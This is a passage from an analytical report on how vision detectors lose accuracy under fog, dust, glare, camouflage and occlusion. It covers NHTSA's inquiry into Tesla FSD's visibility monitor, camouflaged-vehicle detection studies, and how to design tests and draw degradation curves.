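In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on safety. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to act.

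An alert might be softened because it goes off too often. Drivers will learn to ignore a monitor that reacts to every patch of haze, but raising its threshold makes it miss more real degradation. The letter asks for the counts of correct and false alarms, and of correct and missed detections, for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks how many training and test images showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It separately asks about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether these made the system miss more.

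In the letter, the agency also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't reveal the document's contents, and the title, though suggestive, isn't enough to count as an admission.

### Tesla's side

Tesla has changed the monitor since the fatal crash on November 28, 2023. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

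Even on this estimate, most of the incidents would probably have happened the same way. An incident can also be "affected" without being prevented, for example if an alert arrives half a second earlier but the outcome is the same. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, but it said its concerns applied to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated".

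Tesla also claimed on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the software uses the camera sensor's raw light measurements without first processing them into an ordinary picture. That could help if the processing washes out detail the sensor captured. It would help much less in dust or fog, which scatter or block light before it reaches the sensor. In July the agency asked Tesla for the test results and for its view on whether the capability would have helped in each crash.

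More recently, Tesla has pointed to its overall safety record. When it began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026, it claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases" but didn't define these cases or state the baseline (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Tesla also says FSD is nine times safer than a human driver, based on one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD engaged and one per 660,000 for the average US driver. The advantage is only about threefold when the comparison is with people driving Teslas manually with the active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

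Even if the figures are right, they don't disprove the allegation. If 1% of FSD's miles were in dense dust, fog or glare, and a crash were ten times as likely there as elsewhere, the overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if those miles were as safe as the rest. FSD could therefore be much safer than a human on average and still fail to warn drivers in the conditions under investigation.

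Version 15 could raise or lower the risk. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that list better speed handling in bad weather, which would help if it makes the car slow down when visibility drops. The notes also list less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed profiles, where drivers have the least time to respond.

Tesla's public statements may also make drivers less attentive, because a driver who believes them has little reason to take over when dust appears ahead. The July letter includes a post in which Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk responded to a claim that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement matches what the system can do.

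Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, but a memo from NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for at least one answer, about the changes meant to reduce needless braking. The public may see little of Tesla's reply. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version of it exists.

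The case was still open in the autumn, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The investigation seems to have led to no recall or defect finding by early December 2026.

### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

Tesla has been more forthcoming about a related weakness, the difficulty of seeing pets at night. In the autumn of 2026 it moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Musk said the main obstacle to longer hours was making sure the cars don't run over pets such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi news outlet, quotes the remark in a report on the robotaxis' trouble spotting small animals in the dark, and notes that the service ran until midnight when it launched in June 2025.

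A grey kitten on grey tarmac is naturally camouflaged, even though nothing covers it. It differs so little from the road that a camera can detect few edges, and darkness reduces the contrast further. Musk has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, so his remark is good evidence that it exists. But he gave no detection rate, and a kitten is much smaller than a car or an adult pedestrian, so his remark is weak evidence of how well the cars detect either one at night.

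Tesla responded by keeping the service off the road late at night, an operating limit based on a known weakness. A limit based on time of day is easy to enforce, but dust and glare don't occur at set times, so a limit on those depends on a monitor that can recognise them.

### Mines, farms and railways

Dust and mud are routine in quarries and ploughed fields, but documented camera failures are harder to find there than on roads. No regulator seems to have published anything on haul trucks, tractors or trains comparable to the Tesla investigation. For now, the road cases have to serve as indirect evidence for these vehicles.

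The warning-time calculation also applies here, with different numbers. For example, a driverless haul truck moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that takes 1 second to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second would need 35 metres to stop. If it could recognise an obstacle through dust at 40 metres, it would stop with 5 metres to spare, but at 30 metres it would hit the obstacle at about 16 km/h. A heavy machine may also brake slowly, which reduces the benefit of low speed.

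A driverless truck also has nobody on board to warn, so its monitor has to slow or stop it. In a dusty pit that could happen many times a day, and each stop reduces production. The operator would then have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, much as a carmaker has a reason to quiet an alert that annoys drivers.

The July letter doesn't link any crash to mud or other dirt on a camera lens. The crash scenarios it names are fog, glare and airborne dust, though it includes a question about a December 2024 update to how FSD handles camera cleaning and blocked views. For lens soiling, controlled tests are a better source of evidence than the public record of accidents.

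## Building a test that contains camouflage and occlusion

The Air Force program was right only about 25% of the time when it was given a new sensor, a new angle and more missiles all at once. A controlled test changes one of these and keeps the others the same. That is hard to do with camouflage because few researchers can photograph the same tank in the same field with and without a net. Most use whatever pictures they can find or alter pictures they already have, and both methods limit what they can conclude.

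In the 1990s, the US program MSTAR, which worked on recognizing vehicles in radar images, used the term "extended operating conditions" for known departures from the training data, such as a different viewing angle or a different version of the same vehicle. Its method of naming each departure and testing it separately is worth copying, but its scores don't predict how well camera systems will perform, because radar images look nothing like photographs.

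### Seven vehicles under real camouflage

The test that Stein and colleagues ran at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University is the best published model for testing with nets and foliage. They trained the detector on 360 clear photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle classes, and used another 150 to choose the best version during training. They took the camouflaged photographs from public web pages and found them for only seven of the classes: 93 pictures of vehicles under foliage, 141 under nets and 69 under multi-spectral covers, 303 in total. They compared these with 190 clear photographs of the same seven classes. A clear set with all 15 classes would have mixed the effect of camouflage with differences in how hard the vehicles are to recognise.

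Their detector, GroundingDINO, looks for objects that the user names in text. It had already been trained on several large, general image collections, which helps when there are only 24 examples of a class. They trained it three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across runs was about 2 points, far too little to explain the fall from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP. But it doesn't include the variation that would come from finding a different set of photographs on the web.

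The team then altered copies of the clear training photographs and added them to the training set. One method drew black bars across the picture, 15 to 30 pixels wide, covering 20% to 40% of it. The others used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, with written instructions to add foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers and leave the vehicle's shape alone. In the best mix, a quarter of the training pictures were altered. The test photographs stayed the same and were all real.

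| Altered pictures in training | Clear | All camouflage | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux.2 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, after extra training on real camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Black bars look nothing like camouflage, so their gain of 5.8 points must come mostly from training the detector on partly hidden vehicles. Qwen's pictures gained 13.1 points, so a little under half of that improvement didn't require realism. That share was higher for nets, where the bars gained 8.1 points and Qwen's pictures 14.4, than for foliage, where the bars gained only 4.5 and Qwen's pictures 20.1. Apparently a detector has to be trained on something that looks like leaves to cope with foliage. Mixing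 bars and Qwen's pictures gave a score of 69.9, the same as Qwen's pictures alone.

For multi-spectral covers, adding the edited pictures lowered the score instead, from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen's and to 66.5 with Flux's. Stein and colleagues think the editing models had been trained on few pictures of such covers and drew them badly. In support of this, the score rose to 76.5 after they gave Qwen extra training with 14 pairs of pictures based on real multi-spectral covers. It reached 79.8 when half of the training pictures were altered, though the score over all camouflage then dropped to 64.9.

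Their explanation is plausible, but poor pictures can't fully explain the lower scores, because black bars also lowered the multi-spectral score, to 71.2. Chance may also play a part, since Qwen's drop of 4.5 points is about as large as the standard deviation between its runs (4.6). Stronger evidence that poor pictures do harm comes from the extreme case of a detector trained only on Flux's pictures, which scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on clear ones.

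The high score for multi-spectral covers may also partly reflect the mix of vehicles in that group. Its four vehicle types include the Fennek, a small wheeled scout car that looks quite different from the tracked, turreted vehicles in the rest of the test. Because mAP averages over classes, the Fennek counts for a quarter of the multi-spectral score but only a seventh of the scores for foliage and nets. Recalculating the foliage and net scores on the same four types would make the comparison fairer and require no new photographs.

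A test built from web pictures probably leaves out the best-hidden vehicles, because someone has to know which vehicle is under the net before the photograph can be included. Drone images taken from several hundred metres away would also show the same vehicles in far fewer pixels than these close-ups, so a detector's losses could be larger. Stein and colleagues tested only one detector and acknowledge that some combinations of vehicle and camouflage have few pictures.

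The lack of graded severity is the easiest gap to fill, because someone could go back and estimate how much of each vehicle is hidden. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) does this for bicycles by giving each part its share of the total surface, adding up the visible parts, and subtracting the sum from the whole. For a truck seen from the side, the cargo box might count for 55%, the cab for 25% and the wheels for 20%, so a net over the cargo box alone would give 55% occlusion. The bicycle method uses software to find the parts, but people should do the labelling here, because under camouflage the software may miss a wheel in plain view and record it as hidden.

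### Why the STORE benchmark can't isolate occlusion

A larger test can be less informative if too many things vary in it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested detectors trained on civilian pictures on 3,316 frames from 80 videos of people and vehicles, including tanks and armoured carriers. STORE, a European defence project, recorded the videos at two sites. The footage includes snow and rain, and trees hide some of the objects. The best detector reached an average precision of only 29.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

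The study has no separate scores for hidden objects and objects in plain view, so we can't tell how much of the poor result is due to the snow and trees. All the ground footage comes from Kongsberg in Norway and all the aerial footage comes from Fontevraud in France, so the viewpoint changes together with the site and the weather. Objects also look smaller from the air. No detector reached a score of 10 (averaged over the ten box cutoffs) on small objects seen from the air, while every detector without extra training reached at least 41 on large ones. Small size alone could account for much of the poor result.

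Some of the errors may be harmless. The people who labelled the frames included a tank's gun barrel in its box, but the detectors sometimes left it out. If the barrel takes up a third of the box's length, a detection that omits it can't have an IoU above 0.67. It passes the 0.5 cutoff but fails six of the ten cutoffs in the usual mAP, even though it would satisfy an operator. The same problem arises when a net hides one end of a vehicle. A test therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, on whether the true box covers the whole object or just the visible part.

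The scoring is also generous. To use civilian detectors, Liezenga and colleagues merged all vehicle classes into one, which included boats and airplanes for detectors trained on the common COCO dataset. A tank reported as a boat would therefore count as correct. This suited their question of whether civilian training is good enough for finding military objects, but it means that misnaming, which seems to cause much of the loss under nets, doesn't count as an error.

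The overall score also depends on the mix of footage. Extra training on civilian drone pictures raised the best detector's score from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial frames but lowered it from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground frames. Its overall score fell from 29.3 to 27.3. About 80% of the frames are from the ground, so a buyer who looked only at the overall score would reject the version that is better for a drone.

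STORE has one advantage over photographs from the web, which is that no public detector can have trained on its footage, because the footage is private and new. Labelling each vehicle by how much of it is hidden, then comparing vehicles of similar size within one site, would come much closer to isolating the effect of occlusion.

### Models built for camouflage

Some computer vision models are built specifically to find camouflaged animals, but they may not handle every kind of camouflage equally well. In *SLENet*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them on DeepCamo, a collection of underwater pictures of 16 kinds of marine life. These models trace the animal's outline instead of drawing a box around it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in structure, the best of them, SAM2-UNet, scored 0.880 on a standard collection of camouflaged animals but 0.741 on DeepCamo. Its average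 error per pixel more than doubled, from 0.021 to 0.045.

Some of DeepCamo's pictures come from the same standard collection, so Huang and colleagues removed any that the models could have trained on, which left 1,907 of 2,493. Otherwise, the models might have scored well by reproducing answers from their training data.

SAM2-UNet scores 0.859 on a different set of 562 DeepCamo pictures, apparently after training on other pictures from the collection. If so, unfamiliar surroundings caused most of the drop in score, and the animals were not much harder to find once the model had been trained on underwater scenes. Water also adds blur and colour shifts, so this isn't a pure test of camouflage. Still, finding a moth on bark doesn't show that a model can find a flatfish on sand, let alone a truck under a net. A model needs to be tested with the actual cover in the actual setting, even if it or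 its dataset is labelled "camouflage".

### Rubble, dust and mud

Some tests include rubble, but it is pasted onto photographs. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) used photographs of 196 models of car, covering up to 90% of the picture with cut-outs of real foliage, smoke or rubble, and made other versions with plain grey patches. A model trained only on uncovered cars lost more accuracy to vegetation and rubble than to smoke or grey patches. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model suggest this was because it often responded to the leaves and rubble themselves, whereas under grey patches it kept using the visible parts of the car.

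This fits the earlier prediction that rubble should behave more like a net than like paint, although pasting rubble onto civilian cars tests that prediction only indirectly. It also means that tests using grey patches, which many researchers choose because they are easy to draw, probably underestimate the loss.

How the cover is spread also matters. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), a TNO team drew five grey patterns over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, in steps of 5% of the picture. For one fairly large model, accuracy averaged over all steps was 78.9% of its accuracy on uncovered photographs when the cover was in solid pieces, and 61.3% when it was in fine streaks and dots. With about 80% of the picture covered, upright bars lowered accuracy by 21.6 points and rain-like streaks lowered it by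 60.2. A test report that gives only the percentage covered therefore omits important information about the pattern. Nets and thin foliage may be more like the streaks, because they spread over the whole vehicle.

Part of that difference may arise because van Woerden and colleagues measured cover as a percentage of the picture, not of the vehicle. One of their solid patterns slides in from the left, so it can cover a lot of background before it reaches the vehicle. They also ran each test only once. Both TNO tests used models that name the vehicle in a picture but don't have to detect it, so neither test shows how often a detector would miss it.

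The measured loss from real dust is surprisingly small. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports off-road test track results for a model that assigns every pixel to a category. The best score was 87.54% in clear daylight and 85.60% on dusty pictures. A score over all pixels depends mostly on large areas, so it is weak evidence of how well the model detects small objects, such as a distant truck. The result would also be less informative if the model had trained on dusty pictures from the same track.

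The same study replaced clear pictures with dusty ones in steps, from none to all, and the score declined along the way. The steps changed how many pictures were dusty, not how dusty each one was, so they don't test the effect of severity. A model that failed suddenly at a certain density of dust would produce much the same gradual decline.

Nobody seems to have published how much accuracy a detector loses when there is real mud on the lens or the object. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) includes a photograph taken through a car's rear camera after off-road driving on wet ground, but gives no detection rate for it. According to the survey, one can't record the same view both clean and soiled in real driving. Researchers have therefore turned to artificial dirt, and Beránek and colleagues describe scarce data as a problem for the whole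 field.

### Real, staged, edited or simulated pictures

A tester can get pictures from four sources. Staged pictures, in which the tester controls the scene, are the most convincing and usually the most expensive.

| Source | Cost | Realism | What a result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures from the web or the field | Low per picture, but the right ones are scarce | Full, with no control over the scene | That a loss occurs in pictures like these, but seldom what caused it |
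| Staged photographs | High: vehicles, a site, people and time | Full, at one place and season | How much one factor costs, other things equal |
| Edited photographs | Low, even for thousands | Anything from good to absurd | Which of several models copes better; how the amount and layout of cover matter |
| Simulated scenes | High to build, then low | Often weak in texture and dirt | Effects of exact cover, angle and distance, inside the simulation |

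Artificially altered pictures can far outnumber real ones. For drone pictures in fog, *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) uses 11,000 pairs of clear and artificially foggy pictures, and a test set of 600 real ones. For construction sites, Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, made 34,199 edited pictures from 3,109 real scenes, eleven per scene. Each edited picture is paired with its original, so a test can change the weather while keeping the scene, objects and camera position the same. The listed conditions include rain, fog and night but not dust or mud, which is odd for construction sites.

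Simulation is most useful for measuring exactly how much of an object is hidden. *DeOcc-1-to-3* (2025), on 3D reconstruction, places one computer-made object in front of another and sorts the results into five levels of occlusion. Every hidden pixel can be counted because the scene is computer-generated. Drawing shapes over real photographs gives similar control. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which way an object faces when a black rectangle covers from 0% to 80% of its bounding box, in steps of 10%.

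In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited pictures can stand in for real ones. They ran a range of models on real street scenes in bad conditions and on clear scenes altered by software, then checked whether the models that did well on one set also did well on the other. Averaged over 15 kinds of alteration, the correlation was 0.759, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

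How realistic an artificial effect looked was a poor guide to how well it predicted real performance. The artificial snow doesn't look like real snow to a person, yet it predicted real performance best. Pictures overlaid with frost predicted performance in real fog (0.680) better than artificial fog did. The study didn't include dust, but dust affects a picture much as fog does, so there is some reason to doubt artificial dust until someone checks it.

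Even a high correlation only helps with choosing between models. If three models with equal scores in clear conditions lose 5, 10 and 15 points in artificial snow, and 25, 30 and 35 in real snow, the correlation is perfect, but the artificial test understates every loss by 20 points. Agnihotri and colleagues reasonably call synthetic tests a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs to know the absolute loss, and measuring that requires some real pictures.

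A sensible compromise is to use edited pictures for many levels of cover and stage two or three of those levels. If recall with 40% of the truck covered is 60% on the edited pictures and 58% on the staged ones, the rest of the edited results are probably usable. If recall on the staged pictures is 35%, the edited ones lack something that affects recall, and making more of them won't fix that.

### A sample test matrix

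Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a detector can find a certain truck under nets, dirt and dust. The test's baseline is an uncovered, clean truck in daylight, seen from the side at 50 metres through a clean lens. Each row of the table changes one factor and leaves the others at the baseline.

| Factor | Baseline | Levels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net or branches | None | 20%, 40%, 60% | Share of the truck's area in the baseline picture that the cover hides |
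| Mud or rubble on the truck | None | 20%, 40%, 60% | The same |
| Dust in the air | None | 75%, 50%, 25% | Remaining contrast of a black-and-white board beside the truck |
| Mud on the lens | None | 5%, 15%, 30% | Share of the picture that the mud blocks |
| Distance | 50 m | 100, 150, 200 m | Measured on the ground |

These levels are examples, and finding an abrupt drop will require more closely spaced levels wherever the score begins to fall. The number of photographs needed per condition depends on how small a drop in score the buyer wants to detect.

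The table includes distance because its effect can easily be mistaken for that of another condition, such as dust. In *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025), a system detected all the objects, such as cones and barriers, within 4 metres, but 95.2% at 6 metres and 64.3% at 10 metres. If a tester took the clear pictures at 6 metres and the dusty ones at 10, the detection rate would fall by about 31 percentage points even if the dust had no effect.

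A tester can cover most of the table with a parked truck and a camera on a tripod, photographing the truck bare and then again as the net is added in stages. The tester should also record how the net is laid out, because a solid sheet over the rear and loose netting over the whole truck may both hide 40% but are different tests. For mud on the lens, the tester can put a removable clear plate in front of the camera and take a clean and a muddy picture of the same view within a minute, which is difficult for drivers to do.

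Dust is harder to control because it drifts, so the tester can't set its density in advance. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a laser-sensor experiment in which a vehicle raises a dense cloud, with cones and a mannequin behind the dust. The setup would suit cameras equally well. It is easier to film continuously and sort the frames afterwards by the contrast of the board.

The next step is to choose which combinations of factors to test. Testing every mix of five factors at four levels each, counting the baseline as a level, would take 1,024 conditions. Changing one factor at a time takes 16, including the baseline, and adding each pair of factors at their middle levels brings the total to 26. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which tests software that robots use to map their surroundings and locate themselves, applies a similar idea. It simulates four levels of dirt on the lens,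 then combines the dirt with rain or a cracked lens. In these combinations both problems get worse together, so testers who expect heavy rain on a nearly clean lens have to add that case.

The pairs show whether the losses in recall simply add up. Suppose recall is 95% at the baseline, 85% with the net at 40%, and 80% with the dust at half contrast. If the losses add up, recall with net and dust together should be about 70%. A result of 40% would mean that two conditions that look tolerable separately are dangerous together, and that a buyer who relied on the single-factor tests alone would have been misled.

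The confidence threshold must stay the same in every test condition. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures, sets each model's threshold once per dataset, at the value that best balances precision and recall on clear pictures, and keeps it for all 28 conditions. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would raise the scores, but nobody in the field can do that when a dust cloud appears. The tester should report misses, misnamings and false alarms separately at the fixed threshold.

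To measure false alarms, the test needs pictures without a truck. The tester should photograph the same net over a pile of rocks, and the empty field in the same dust. A detector trained on camouflaged vehicles may have learned to report a vehicle whenever a net appears, and the tester can't discover this if every picture contains a truck.

The matrix leaves out patterns computed to fool a detector, which need a separate test. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that such patterns cut average precision by more than 38%.

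Finally, a few people who know the vehicles should try to name them in the same photographs. Project Maven's published figures lack this comparison for snow. The people's scores at each level of cover would help the buyer decide whether to get a better detector or use another sensor or angle.

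## Measuring whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly

Suppose the buyer's detector finds 95% of the trucks when they are bare and 30% when nets cover 80% of each truck. As with the invented detectors A and B, these two numbers fit both a steady decline and a sudden drop. At 40% cover, recall would be about 63% if it fell steadily, but it could be 95% if the sudden drop happens at a higher level of cover, or 30% if it happens at a lower one.

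### Drawing the curve

The tester first needs a severity scale in units that someone else can measure, because words such as "heavy" are too vague. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) compared several pedestrian datasets and found that "heavy" occlusion starts above 35% cover in one and above 80% in another. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), detectors trained on clear days lost up to 62.9% of their performance at night, but "night" covers both a lit street and an unlit road, so the tester also needs to measure the light level.

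Every level should show the same trucks, because otherwise a dip in the curve may only mean that one level had the harder trucks.

The curve should show recall at the threshold the system will use. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that research on detection in bad weather usually reports average precision or mAP instead. A low threshold can make a detector seem to handle occlusion better than it does. In tests by Gilroy and colleagues, the SSD detector still found most pedestrians at up to 60% occlusion, but it raised about 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN. In one example image, SSD's correct box scored about 0.2, so SSD would have missed that pedestrian with a threshold of 0.5. It also produced 83 false boxes in that image, while Faster R-CNN produced 3 and gave its correct box a score of 0.88.

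Finally, the tester reports the range of severity over which recall falls from 90% to 10%. Here is an invented example:

| Share of truck covered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96% | 94% | 91% | 62% | 21% | 6% |

The tester can find the two ends by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used this method to estimate the severity at which accuracy reaches 50%. In the example, recall falls to 90% at about 20% cover and to 10% at about 47% cover, so the range is about 27 percentage points wide. A detector that declined steadily from 95% on bare trucks to 5% at 90% cover would have a range of 80 points, from 5% to 85% cover.

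Both ends of the range matter, because a narrow range that starts at 60% cover may be much safer than a wide one that starts at 5%. The spacing of the tested levels limits how precisely the range can be measured. In the example, recall falls 70 points between 20% and 40% cover, so the tester should add levels at 25% and 35%.

Some detectors don't reach 90% recall even in clear conditions. For those, the tester can use 90% and 10% of the clear-condition recall instead, and should report having done so. If recall is still above 10% at the highest level tested, the upper end of the range is unknown.

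A single summary score can't show whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly. Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy at different levels of cover by the area under the curve, which is useful for comparing models, but a steady decline from 100% to zero has the same area as a sudden drop halfway along. The best-known benchmarks for damaged pictures share this problem because their headline scores average over the levels of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C (2019) applies 15 kinds of damage, including fog and snow, at five levels each, and Michaelis and colleagues extended the idea to detectors in the same year. The curve has to be plotted from the separate results for each level.

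There is no agreed width below which a drop counts as abrupt. A practical approach is to compare the range of severity over which accuracy falls with how well people in the field can judge severity. If an operator can't tell 20% cover from 45%, the detector in the example can go from reliable to almost useless with no change in cover that the operator would notice.

### Drones in fog

The clearest accuracy curve for a detector comes from Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained a detector, YOLOv5m, on clear videos of small drones filmed from the ground. They then added artificial fog to the test videos at ten densities, keeping the drones, backgrounds and camera positions the same at each density. The table gives the results for clear video and the first six densities. The contrast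 row is calculated from their fog formula for a full-size frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

| Fog density β | Clear | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast left at the picture's centre | 100% | 11% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Recall | 91.9% | 74.5% | 58.0% | 38.2% | 36.2% | 18.7% | 8.3% |
| Precision | 97.1% | 86.6% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 25.8% |
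| mAP | 56.7 | 37.3 | 27.8 | 18.8 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.6 |

On this curve, recall drops steeply, by 36 points between densities of 0.05 and 0.07, and falls below 10% just before 0.10. Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that comparing clear pictures with one bad condition underestimates the risk, and these figures support that conclusion.

The paper also reports that the steepest drop comes at the onset of fog, between clear video and a density of 0.05. This interval has the largest drop in mAP between neighbouring levels, but it is five times as wide as the others. Recall falls by about 3.5 points per 0.01 of density within it, then by 16 to 20 points in each of the next two 0.01 steps. Because the study took no measurements inside the interval, recall could have fallen below 90% anywhere in it. The 90-to-10 range is therefore between about 0.05 and 0.10 wide, a big uncertainty for a study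 with ten fog levels.

The study describes densities of 0.05 to 0.10 as light to moderate fog, but the contrast row shows that at 0.05 the centre of the frame, where most of the drones are, keeps only 11% of its contrast. Recall drops 17 points as contrast falls from 100% to 11%, then another 66 points as contrast falls from 11% to 1%. So the detector tolerates a lot of fog before its recall collapses. At 1% contrast, black and white differ by about 3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary picture, and a person might not see the drone either.

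In a control run with the fog spread evenly over the frame, the lightest density lowered mAP by only about 7.5 points, compared with 19.4 in the main test. Levy Birkental and colleagues interpret the control as confirming that fog density drives the decline. It probably does, but some of the early loss in the main test must come from putting the thickest fog where the drones are.

The drop at a fixed threshold may be even steeper than the table shows. The study doesn't report the threshold used for its recall figures, which may have varied. Between 0.07 and 0.08, recall barely changes while precision falls by more than half, as one would expect if the threshold had been lowered. In a separate analysis of one training run, which counted only detections scoring at least 0.25, almost no correct detections remained at 0.09, where the table still shows a recall of 18.7%. *A Task-Driven Evaluation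 of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that fog reduces recall much more than precision, so the sharp drop in precision is another reason to suspect that the threshold changed.

A second version of the detector, trained on both clear and foggy video, loses recall later and slightly more gradually. Its recall is 89.6% in clear video, 70.9% at 0.10 and 25.1% at 0.14, the thickest fog. Recall falls by 12 to 15 points with each of the last three increases in fog.

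These results cover one type of detector, one kind of object and artificial fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues point out that WARLearn, a detector adapted to the same kind of fog, had a stable score over the same fog densities. They think the results differ because WARLearn detects ordinary objects in busy scenes, whereas a drone against the sky has little contrast even without fog. WARLearn's training on fog could explain the difference just as well.

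### Curves for partly hidden objects

Covering an object can also produce a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a steep fall. In the black-rectangle test in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, the model judged which way an object was facing with these results:

| Share of bounding box covered | 0% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 44.0% | 20.4% |

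Accuracy falls by 9 points as cover rises from 0% to 50%, then by another 50 points as cover rises to 80%. A tester who stopped at 50% would have called the model robust. During training, the model had seen objects behind one or two patches, each covering 5% to 30% of the picture. It therefore copes with roughly as much cover as it saw in training and fails beyond that.

Pedestrian detectors show a similar bend, but the evidence for a sudden drop is weaker. Gilroy and colleagues tested seven detectors on 820 pedestrians, sorted into ten bands from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden. They measured cover as a share of the body's surface, adapting a method doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, generally began to fall markedly above 50% cover, or above 30% for the RetinaNet detector. The bands mostly contain different people, so poses and backgrounds vary along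 with the cover. Some bands have as few as 55 people, so the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points when recall is near 50%.

Two models can lose accuracy at very different rates as more of the same pictures is covered. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided pictures into 196 squares and blacked out a random selection. With half of the squares gone, ResNet50, an older convolutional network, correctly named 0.1% of the pictures, while a transformer of about the same size named 70%. A larger transformer named 37% with 90% of the squares gone. Architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. They note that transformers typically train on heavily altered pictures, which could help them with missing squares.

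Human curves seem smoother. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, showed 50 people outlines of everyday objects broken into fragments, at nine levels from 12% to 100% of the maximum number. People had 12 answers to choose from. Their accuracy closely followed the logarithm of the number of fragments:

accuracy = 0.29 × ln(x) − 0.51,

where x is the percentage of fragments shown. This gives about 82% accuracy at 100% of the fragments, 52% at 35% and 21% at 12%. Each halving of the fragments costs about 20 points, with no sudden drop anywhere.

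The average curve for the computer models in that study is even flatter, but only because most had already failed. Without extra training on fragments, their fitted accuracy is about 15% even with every fragment present, and guessing gives 8%. Most of these models did very well on unbroken outlines, so almost all of the loss happens between an unbroken outline and one with every fragment present. The study tested no level in between, so it can't show whether that loss is gradual or abrupt. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, came close to human accuracy, so not all models have this weakness.

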